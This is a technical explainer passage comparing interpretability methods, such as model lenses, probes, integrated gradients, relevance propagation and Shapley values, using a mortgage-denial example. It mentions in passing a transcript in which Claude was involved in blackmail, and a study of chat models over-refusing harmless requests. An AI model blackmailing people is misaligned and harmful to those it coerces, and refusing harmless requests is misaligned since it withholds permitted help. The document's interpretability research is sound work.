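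Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per text and one backward pass for every number in the residual-stream vector, so a model of Gaperon's size needs 4,096 backward passes per text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but found that ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses on their tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each text, where the vectors have unusual statistics. An analyst writing their own version would need both details. Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe a refinement, the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar vectors and gives more weight to the groups that produce better readings.

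### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known intermediate word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer, like "Mars" in the earlier example. They checked how often each lens ranked that word among its top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

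The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations, and substantially on translation, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that forecasts the next token could reveal little.

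This score counts a success if the word turns up at any layer, so it measures how often a lens misses a word that should be there, but not how often it displays a word that plays no part in the computation. These false alarms may matter more to an analyst looking at one denial, because the analyst would be tempted to believe a word like "risk" in the readings.

The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a larger divergence than the plain logit lens through most of the network. The paper presents this as a strength, since the lens isn't meant to anticipate the output, but it also limits the lens's use for explaining a loan decision. At the final colon, the score for "deny" combines the model's tendency to say the word now with its tendency to say it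 later, for example in a written justification. The layer at which "deny" overtakes "approve" under the Jacobian lens is therefore not the layer at which the model's next-token prediction switches to "deny".

A test that favours neither goal is to remove the direction a lens assigns to the intermediate word and measure how much the output changes. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. Swapping one word's direction for another's also worked more often with the Jacobian lens, as a later section describes.

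In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all gave different readings, and the Jacobian lens's were as noisy as the logit lens's. From about 38% to 58% of the depth, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate words that the logit lens mostly missed. After that, the Jacobian and logit readings gradually converged, while the tuned lens continued to show the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three gave the same reading. Correcting the lens therefore makes more of the earlier layers readable, but not the earliest ones.

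The Jacobian lens is also still limited to single tokens, so when a transcript involved blackmail, it showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension that builds a direction for each of about 12,700 words from passages that lead up to the word. It showed "blackmail" as a whole word, but they warn that it inherits some of the tuned lens's problems. A lens's output also depends on the model's vocabulary. The reviewer found that Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, produced single tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, while an English-only vocabulary has no single token for that phrase.

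### Replications

The reviewer's team had an advance draft and repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 texts. The translation and typing-error tests replicated. The association test scored poorly, but the reviewer counted it as a success because relevant words ranked much higher than others. The result on multi-step facts was weak because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thinks could be due to errors in the experiment or a weaker model.

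Despite this, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the central claims and expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses about unusual behaviour. It also expects many false positives and says the lens may well fail to help in any given investigation. Anthropic asked for the review, but the review's list of failed tests makes it more convincing than a simple endorsement.

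An informal test on GPT-2 compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 texts. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were nearly equal, with a rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one. That result is harder to dismiss, because the lens's average over later positions should help there.

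How much this counts against the lens is debatable. The next-token result matches what Gurnee and colleagues found on a much larger model. GPT-2 small and medium have only 124 million and 355 million parameters, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for intermediate words. The lens was also fitted on just 30 sequences, but that is probably not the main reason it failed, since refitting it on 150 changed little and ten had been enough for Claude. The safest reading is that the lens's advantage so far has support only in large models. A lender with a small model shouldn't assume that the advantage will transfer.

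### When two readers give different answers

Even when a lens is well tested, another method may give a different reading of the same application. Ruscio and Thompson studied factual questions that language models answered wrongly. For each error, they used the logit lens, a fitted affine map similar to the tuned lens, and a trained probe to test whether the correct answer was readable in the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher there than up to eight wrong answers of the same type.

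Across eight models, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the errors with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with the affine map, and 27% to 31% with the probe. A control probe trained on random labels reached only 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. All three methods therefore detect the correct answer at above-chance and roughly similar rates.

However, the readers often disagree about which errors are readable. The overlap between the logit lens and the affine map was 0.36 to 0.59. Overlap is the number of cases that both flag divided by the number that at least one flags. If each flags 40 cases out of 100 and they share 24, the overlap is 24 / 56 = 0.43. Only 10% to 16% of the errors had an answer that all three readers found readable. An average rate can look stable across methods while the result for a single case depends on the method. An analyst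 who claims that "approve" was readable inside the model before it denied this loan would therefore have to name the reader.

The logit lens can also miss information that probes detect. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models film clips and questions containing one false detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. In three models, OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, probes detected false visual details from the internal vectors with 83% to 99% accuracy. In the same models, the probability that the logit lens gave to the letter of the correct answer peaked at 4% or less.

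That gap overstates what the lens missed, because the probe had to detect a false detail while the lens measured the probability of an answer letter. A classifier given only the wording of the questions reached 73%, so part of the probe's success needed no video. The lens results are also suspicious. OmniVinci answered 75% of ordinary visual questions correctly, so the right letter must have become likely by the output, yet its peak probability under the lens on those questions was 0.5%. Either the last step produces nearly all of that probability, or the normalisation didn't suit these models. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned lens might have shown more, and base their claim on the probes.

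Despite these doubts, the model may hold information about ethnicity even if no word about it appears in the lens readings for the mortgage application. That information may lie along a direction that matches no single token.

### Frequent words and the choice of fitting text

The logit lens gives some tokens high probability whatever the input. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's lens probability over many texts and compared it with the average in the final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it were wrong about individual texts. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens.

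Word frequency accounts for part of such preferences, even at the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson split each final score into a baseline, from the average vector over all questions, and a remainder specific to the question. The baseline scores correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57. In 67% to 82% of the errors, the baseline already favoured the model's wrong answer. But removing the frequency-related direction corrected only 2% to 5% of the errors, so a preference for common words rarely explains a wrong answer by itself.

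For a loan decision, the same split is an alternative to correcting with a blank application. Suppose the margin for this applicant at layer 12 is −0.6, which favours approval, and the average over 200 other applications is −0.9. This application then pushes the margin 0.3 towards denial compared with a typical one, even though the raw reading favours approval.

Token frequency can also distort a comparison between lenses. In the GPT-2 test, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrices made the Jacobian lens appear better at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, and there were only nine different ones across all 60 texts. Common tokens are often close to correct, so a lens can score well even if its output barely depends on the text. Reading the top tokens is an easy way to catch this.

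A lens's output also depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted two Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B, one on English text and one on Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, although they were applied to identical vectors. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses differed on up to 87%. The researchers varied only the language, so it is still unclear how much a lens fitted on loan files would differ from one fitted on general English text.

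The Sparse Readout Prism is their method for finding out what such readings have in common. It learns a set of feature directions from the unembedding matrix and writes each token's row as

row = average row + weighted sum of a few features + remainder

Subtracting the row for "approve" from the row for "deny" cancels the average. Multiplying the result by the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix then splits the margin into one contribution per feature, plus a remainder:

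margin = sum over features of (weight in "deny" − weight in "approve") × (vector · feature) + remainder

In their example, Qwen3.5-2B continues a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and "filed a". The score for "bug" exceeds that for "insect" by 20.37. The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest features concern software defects. On 20 ambiguous words, eight features per sense identified the intended sense with 90% accuracy in the same model, compared with 41% when the features came from shuffled labels. "Deny" also has several senses, such as refusing a request and disputing a claim, and this method could help identify which one a layer's score reflects.

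The English and German lenses on Qwen often disagreed, but at one layer the method found the same leading feature behind their top tokens for 81% of prompts. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which word to display for similar content. Across six models, though, the method reproduced only 72% to 81% of the tested score differences with the right sign and less than 50% error, so an analyst has to check its error on the specific margin being explained. It also explains only the score that the lens produced, even if the lens misread the layer.

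### Choosing a lens for one decision

The plain logit lens is a sensible starting point for the mortgage denial. It needs no fitting, so its results don't depend on a choice of fitting text, and a correction makes little difference in the last few layers. If the plain lens shows the margin turning toward denial only in late layers, a fitted lens is worth trying, because the plain lens would show the same thing if the model had represented the denial in different coordinates since its middle layers.

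The tuned lens is better for finding how early the outcome was predictable, or when the plain lens returns nonsense or repeats the input. The analyst can check whether an early "deny" is related to this applicant by taking the same reading for applications that the model approved. If those also give "deny" at that layer, the reading probably comes from the fitted constant or from a general tendency to predict that word. If they don't, the result still shows only that the denial was predictable at that layer, not that the model had already reached it.

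The Jacobian lens is suited to looking for unspoken steps toward the verdict, such as "debt" or "risk" at a layer where neither verdict stands out yet. It requires gradients, and the best evidence that it works comes from large models. Before using it on the application, the analyst should try it on questions that the model answers correctly and whose intermediate steps are known. Any words it turns up in the application are candidates to test with an intervention, because the expected rate of false positives is too high to report them as findings.

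A probe is better than any of the lenses for detecting a specific piece of information that may have no token of its own, such as the applicant's ethnicity. Like the lenses, though, it can only show that the information was present.

The tuned lens and the plain lens can give different readings and both be correct. If the tuned lens shows "deny" ahead from layer 15 and the plain lens shows it ahead only from layer 24, the denial may have been predictable from layer 15 but readable in the output's coordinates only from layer 24. The layers in between may have been making the decision or only converting it to those coordinates, and finding out which requires intervening on them.

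## Crediting input tokens by tracing the score back through the model

A lens can show "deny" becoming more likely from layer to layer at the final colon, but not which part of the application caused the change. The token attribution methods in this section start from a chosen score and trace it back through the layers to the embeddings of the input tokens.

A function small enough to check by hand shows how these methods differ. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant with at least one of two adverse flags, such as a recent default or an income that nobody could verify. Each flag is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the refusal score is

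f = min(1, x1 + x2)

This applicant has both flags, so the score is 1. Either flag alone would have been enough.

### Gradients and flat regions

The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all inputs. In a linear model, the gradients are the coefficients, which measure sensitivity but not contribution. If the coefficient of the debt ratio is 0.03, a ratio of 47 adds 1.41 to the score and a ratio of 30 adds 0.9, although the gradient is the same. Gradient times input accounts for the input's size by multiplying each gradient by the input's value. In a linear model, these products add up to the score, apart from any constant.

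Both methods fail on the two flags. The flags sum to 2, and the function is flat above 1, so a slight change in either flag has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. If an applicant were refused on two grounds, each sufficient alone, the explanation would include neither.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) sets out a basic requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must get some credit. The gradient can violate this requirement, because the score may rise as the input moves away from the baseline and then level off before the input reaches its actual value, leaving a gradient near zero. This could affect the clearest refusals most, since a file with several serious problems may be far into the range where the score is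 flat.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x', the credit of feature i is

credit_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i at x' + α(x − x') dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line.

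With the baseline (0, 0), both flags equal α along the line and the score is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each flag is 1 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.5, so each flag gets a credit of 0.5. The credits add up to 1, the difference between the score with both flags and the score with neither.

This property is called completeness, and it holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, including networks with kinks like this one. Completeness also implies sensitivity. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a credit their meaning. Curved paths between the same two points would also give the right sum. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because, among methods that follow a single path, only this one always gives equal credit to two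 interchangeable inputs with equal values.

Software approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. With a zero baseline and one point, placed at the input, the method is the same as gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. With five points, each flag gets 0.4, because only the first two points fall where the function is rising, so the credits sum to 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, they sum to 0.96.

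Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing this sum with the actual difference in scores and adding steps if the two don't match. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The check detects only numerical error, so the sum can match even when the baseline is a poor choice.

Removing one flag doesn't change the score here, and removing both lowers it by 1, so a credit of 0.5 also isn't the effect of removing a flag. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based credits describe a model relative to a reference, and can be used to predict the effect of an intervention only under further assumptions that studies rarely state.

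### The choice of baseline

Suppose the baseline is (1, 0), an applicant with only the first flag. The score is 1 all along the line to (1, 1), so both flags get 0. This is correct because the lender would refuse both applicants, so there is no difference to explain. But someone who saw only the zeros would conclude that neither flag mattered.

For text there are three common kinds of baseline, and each makes a different comparison.

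The zero-vector baseline replaces each token's embedding with zeros, which compares the application with an absence of signal. No real token has this vector, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. It can cause numerical problems in models like Llama, which normalise each vector at the start of every layer. A vector at 1% of its length normalises to nearly the same result as at full length, so much of the change in the score may occur very close to the baseline. Evenly spaced steps can miss that change, and the credits will then fail the convergence check.

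A padding token is filler that software adds to make texts the same length. It has its own row in the embedding table, and using it as the baseline compares the application with a text of the same length and no content. However, models normally ignore padded positions, so training may have given the token's vector no particular meaning, and a padding baseline may be as artificial as a zero baseline.

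A neutral applicant is a second application with ordinary values in the same places, for example a debt ratio of 30% instead of 47%. The credits explain why the model refused this applicant and not the neutral one, which is usually what the applicant wants to know. The two texts have to line up token by token. The tokens they share, such as the instruction and the word "Decision", get exactly 0 credit because x_i − x'_i is 0 there.

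Suppose the neutral applicant has a margin of −0.9, so the model would approve. The refused applicant has a margin of 1.3, so the credits must sum to the difference, 2.2. They might be 1.3 for the debt ratio, 0.7 for the loan-to-value ratio, 0.3 for the credit score and −0.1 for the name. If the neutral applicant had a loan-to-value ratio high enough for a refusal, the debt ratio could get zero credit, just as the second flag did. The analyst should therefore confirm that the model approves the neutral applicant, and report that applicant's values along with the credits.

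### Paths through distributions

The choice of any single neutral applicant as the baseline is somewhat arbitrary. Expected gradients, one of the variants that Sarpong and Commey survey, averages the credits over many baselines drawn from the data. If the four combinations of flags are equally common, each flag gets a credit of 0 with three of the baselines and 0.5 with the fourth, for an average of 0.125. The two averages add up to 0.25, the difference between this applicant's score of 1 and the average score of 0.75.

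Each of these baselines still requires a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the points on that line may be unlike anything the model saw in training. For example, the vector halfway between those for "30" and "47" belongs to no token. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, showed how this can distort credits. They explained a function of two inputs at one fixed point while moving a small bump in the function around a circle that stayed far from that point. The credits from integrated gradients changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the point.

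Their alternative, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions instead of single inputs. It starts with a broad distribution, narrows it to the actual input, and credits each feature with its share of the change in the model's average output. The bump still affected the credits, but less, because the early averages covered a wide region.

For the two flags, let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that each flag is present. The average score is

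G = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Both probabilities start at 0.5, where G is 0.75, and rise together to 1. The first flag's credit is the integral of 1 − p from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.125, and the second flag gets the same credit. This agrees with expected gradients, as expected for a function this simple.

| Baseline for the two flags | Score at baseline | Credit of each flag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 0 | 0.5 |
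| First flag only | 1 | 0 |
| Average applicant | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every measure Murphy and Shrestha reported for ImageNet photographs, and its largest leads were on measures that use the sign of the credits. They also tested it on tabular data, starting each feature from its distribution in the training data. This would suit a lender's spreadsheet, but the method draws features independently, so the early samples can include applicants who couldn't exist. Murphy and Shrestha didn't test it on language models, and it isn't obvious what a broad distribution over texts should contain.

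### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients needs many runs on artificial inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses only the actual run. It starts with the output score as "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time, ideally without changing the total. In the basic rule that Sarpong and Commey give, each input to a unit receives a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it fed in:

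R_i = z_i / (sum of all z) × R

Here z_i is the input's value times its weight. If a unit computes min(1, x1 + x2) and both flags are 1, each contributes 1 of the total of 2, so each gets half of the relevance, 0.5. The flat region doesn't affect this split because the rule uses the size of the inputs, not the slope.

But another network can compute the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). When both flags are present, the inner unit outputs 0, so it has no relevance to pass back and both flags get 0. (A common variant of the rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero here.) LRP therefore violates the requirement that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs give identical credits, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

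How serious this is depends on the purpose of the explanation. If two models always produce the same output for the same applicant, that applicant should arguably receive the same reasons from both. If an analyst wants to describe one model's computation, some dependence on the implementation is appropriate, though the zeros in this example are hard to defend.

Attention layers need additional rules because they multiply the weight a head places on a position by the information it copies from there, and both depend on the input. For example, when 2 is multiplied by 3, gradient times input credits each factor with 6, so the credits sum to 12 although the output is 6. Halving each credit makes them sum to 6.

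The weights come from a softmax, which needs a rule of its own. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, adopt one from AttnLRP, a 2024 adaptation of relevance propagation to transformers. It measures how the head's effect on the target would change if it attended slightly more to a position:

sensitivity = attention weight × (effect of this position's content − average effect)

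Suppose a head places a weight of 0.8 on the debt ratio, whose content raises the margin by 2, and 0.2 on the name, whose content has no effect. The average effect is 1.6. The sensitivity is 0.8 × (2 − 1.6) = 0.32 for the debt ratio and 0.2 × (0 − 1.6) = −0.32 for the name. More attention to the name would lower the margin because it would take weight away from the debt ratio. If both positions held the same content, both sensitivities would be 0, because moving attention between them wouldn't change the margin.

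### Turning many numbers into one per token

The methods above credit each number in a token's embedding separately. Adding them up gives the token's credit and preserves completeness. For gradient times input, the sum is the dot product of the token's embedding and its gradient. The plain gradient has no such sum, so analysts usually take the length of the gradient vector, which has no sign.

Some software also sums absolute values for the other methods, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the vector for "47" has two entries, with credits of 3.0 and −2.5, and the vector for "668" has two entries, with credits of 0.6 and 0.4. "668" ranks higher by signed sum (1.0 to 0.5), but "47" ranks higher by absolute sum (5.5 to 1.0). The signed sum is the better measure of contribution because the large opposing credits in "47" nearly cancel in their effect on the score.

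A token's credit is positive if the token raised the chosen score relative to the baseline, and negative if it lowered the score. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their final credit mixes reasons for the denial with reasons against it. To explain a denial, the analyst should keep the signs and can then add the credits of tokens that belong together, such as "47" and "%".

### Why the target should be the margin

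The sign of a token's attribution depends on which target is being explained. If the target is the "deny" logit alone, attribution credits tokens that favour any verdict and misses facts that support a denial by lowering the score of "approve". Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a single logit misses tokens that work by suppressing its competitors.

The decision margin solves both problems. Integrated gradients is linear in the score, so with the same baseline, a token's credit for the margin is its credit for "deny" minus its credit for "approve". If the debt ratio has a credit of 0.2 for "deny" and −0.7 for "approve", its credit for the margin is 0.9, but attributing "deny" alone would show only 0.2.

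As with the layer credits earlier, a probability is a poor target because it barely changes with the margin once the margin is large. In a two-way decision, the gradient of p, the probability of "deny", is the gradient of the margin times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.17 at a margin of 1.3 but 0.0025 at a margin of 6.

### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights are easy to use as credits because every run of the model produces them. For the mortgage decision, an analyst could average the weights from the final colon to each earlier token over the heads of the last layer, or over the heads of all layers.

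Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that a token can influence the output by routes other than attention. The main dispute began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights can lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding such weights separately for each input doesn't show that a trained model could have used them. They added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer.

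In transformers, attention is also harder to trace to input tokens because later layers act on vectors that already mix information from several tokens. The final colon might attend to the "%" after "47" because the vector at that position already contains the debt ratio. Attention rollout, from 2020, accounts for this mixing by multiplying attention weights through the layers. If the colon gives "%" a weight of 0.5, and "%" gave "47" a weight of 0.6 in an earlier layer, then "47" receives 0.3 through "%". Another method from the same year multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies, so attention to a position with little content counts for less.

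Raw attention has done better in recent tests than this history suggests. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues described below, simple averages of attention weights beat integrated gradients on most tasks, while rollout did worse than random scores on one of them. Attention weights are thus a reasonable way to find tokens that matter, and they take little compute. But they are never negative and are the same for "deny" and "approve", so an analyst can't use them to tell which way a token pushed the decision.

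### Layer-wise Target Propagation and its rivals

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts with the answer's unembedding vector and carries it backward through the layers, holding the values from the actual run fixed. This produces an "effective target" vector at each input position. A token's credit is the dot product of its embedding with the effective target at its position.

The head that gave the debt ratio a weight of 0.8 copied content worth 2 towards denial, so that route contributes 1.6. LTP credits half of this, 0.8, to the content and reserves the other half for the routes that determined the head's attention weights. Feed-forward blocks in these models also multiply two quantities, and LTP splits their credit the same way. Since each backward step is linear in the target, an analyst could start from "deny" minus "approve" and get credits for the margin.

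Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three tasks: completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions from a passage (SQuAD v2.0) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb). To score each method, they measured how probable the right answer stayed when only the method's top-ranked tokens were kept, then subtracted how probable it stayed when those tokens were blanked out, so a higher score is better.

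| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
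| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

DePass splits the vectors inside the model into contributions from each token and passes these forward. It took 5,452 seconds on SQuAD, compared with 129 for LTP.

LTP's lead is small on SQuAD, where the answer sits in one short span, and large on IMDb, where the evidence is spread over many words. A mortgage file may be closer to IMDb, since several facts combine in it. However, the input-token comparison didn't include any LRP methods, so the table doesn't show whether LTP improves on the methods most similar to it. The IMDb figure is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 38.26 for what appears to be the same configuration, though LTP leads by a wide margin with either number.

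The paper reports the same ordering on five other models, but its tables contain exceptions. Mean attention beat LTP on IMDb with Llama-2-7B, by 31.85 to 26.32, and DePass beat LTP on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, by 20.50 to 15.83. Integrated gradients varied even more, scoring 61.61 on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, 47.31 with Mistral-7B and 8.60 with Qwen3-4B. A method's results on one model are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

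LTP also gives up completeness, meaning that its credits don't sum to the target logit. Jantsch and colleagues measured the normalised gap between the two, which is 0 for a complete method. It averaged 0.73 for LTP, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient. They trace LTP's gap to the softmax rule, which loses about 2.3% in each layer. An analyst can therefore use LTP to rank the facts in an application, but its credits aren't reliable as percentages of the decision.

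*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) ranks tokens by how they move the model's internal state along its dominant patterns, and reports that this far outperforms integrated gradients on three recent models. It compared the rankings with a list of important words chosen by GPT-4.1, so the result concerns plausibility. The method also uses no target score, so it can't separate reasons for a denial from reasons for an approval.

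A lender that rents its model can't compute the model's gradients, so it might train a stand-in. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* to find words that make chat models refuse harmless requests. They trained a small classifier to predict each model's refusals, ran integrated gradients on the classifier, and divided each word's credit by the word's frequency in English. This served their purpose of generating new test prompts to try on the real models. It would be a weak explanation of a single refusal, because the credits describe the classifier, which can predict the same refusal for different reasons. Dividing by frequency also favours rare words, whatever their effect.

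## Crediting input tokens by removing them

The methods in the previous section require the model's weights. An analyst without them can remove part of the application, run the model again and see how much the score changes. The result depends on which combinations of parts the analyst removes and what replaces them.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one part at a time:

credit_i = f(full text) − f(text without part i)

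A text of 100 words needs 101 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each word.

In the two-flag refusal from the previous section, either flag is enough for a refusal and the applicant has both. Removing one flag leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both flags a credit of 0. The same thing happens when a file repeats a fact. If the application lists a debt ratio of 47% and a loan officer's comment repeats it, removing either mention leaves the other, so both may get almost no credit.

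### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give this procedure for text:

1. Make N copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
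4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its credit.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

sum over copies of weight × (model's score − formula's prediction)²

weight = exp(−distance² / σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The method also limits the formula to a fixed number of words so a person can read the result. The analyst chooses the number of runs, which doesn't depend directly on the length of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing example.

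The two flags give only four possible copies. Suppose the original has weight 1, the copies with one flag have weight 0.5 each, and the copy with no flags has weight 0.1. A linear fit with a constant term gives each flag a credit of 0.2. If all four copies had equal weight, each credit would be 0.5, and if the copy with no flags had weight 0, both credits would be 0. LIME's credits can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 depending on σ, which the applicant will not be told about.

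Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not match a model that is highly non-linear even close to the original text, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits the copies. In the example with credits of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 0.67 for an applicant with no flags, whose true score is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues also consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that analysts shouldn't overlook. Repeating the procedure with new random copies shows how much the credits change by chance.

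### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the text. Start with all parts absent, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value of part i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

credit_i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

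Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the parts in S are present. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Two flags can be added in two orders. In each order, the first flag raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each flag's average contribution, and therefore its credit, is 0.5. As with integrated gradients, the credits sum to the difference between the full score and the score with everything absent.

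Lundberg and Lee argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties. The credits sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Absent parts get no credit. If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination of parts, that part's credit doesn't fall.

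An exact calculation requires the score of every subset, which for 100 words takes 2^100 runs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Sampling orders is one way to reduce the number of runs. Each order needs 99 runs between the empty and the full text, and all orders share the runs on those two texts, so 50 orders need 4,952 runs in total.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses a regression like LIME's instead. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

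weight(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the formula has to match both exactly. The two flags' credits must therefore sum to 1. The two applicants with only one flag both score 1 and have equal weight, so the best fit gives each flag 0.5.

With 100 words, the subsets that lack a single word have a combined weight of 1, while all the subsets of 50 words together have a weight of only 0.04. Nearly complete and nearly empty texts therefore get the most weight. LIME's weights instead fall steadily with distance from the full text. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor of KernelSHAP, found that the choice of weights considerably affects how non-linear effects are divided among features. It also found regression much more accurate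 than sampling feature orders on two non-linear test models, one of which used 3 of 100 features.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the regression is guaranteed to return the Shapley values only when it includes every subset, although simulations show it can come close with far fewer.

| Method | Runs for a text of 100 words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| LIME | Analyst's choice, for example 5,000 |
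| Shapley values, exact | About 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Shapley values, 50 sampled orders | 4,952 |
| KernelSHAP | Analyst's choice, usually thousands |

### What the applicant should change

Clearing both flags would reverse the refusal, but clearing only one would have no effect. An applicant who sees leave-one-out credits of 0 and 0 might conclude that neither flag mattered and leave both alone. Shapley credits of 0.5 and 0.5 wrongly suggest that clearing one flag gets the applicant halfway to approval.

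A second rule makes the problem clearer. Suppose another lender refuses only applicants who have both flags.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | Shapley | What reverses the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Clearing both flags |
| Both flags are needed | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Clearing either flag |

The Shapley values are identical under the two rules, even though the applicants need opposite advice. Leave-one-out gives different credits under each rule, but under the second they sum to 2 when the score has changed by only 1. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of one change to this file, while Shapley values divide the score fairly among the file's parts.

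Such differences are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

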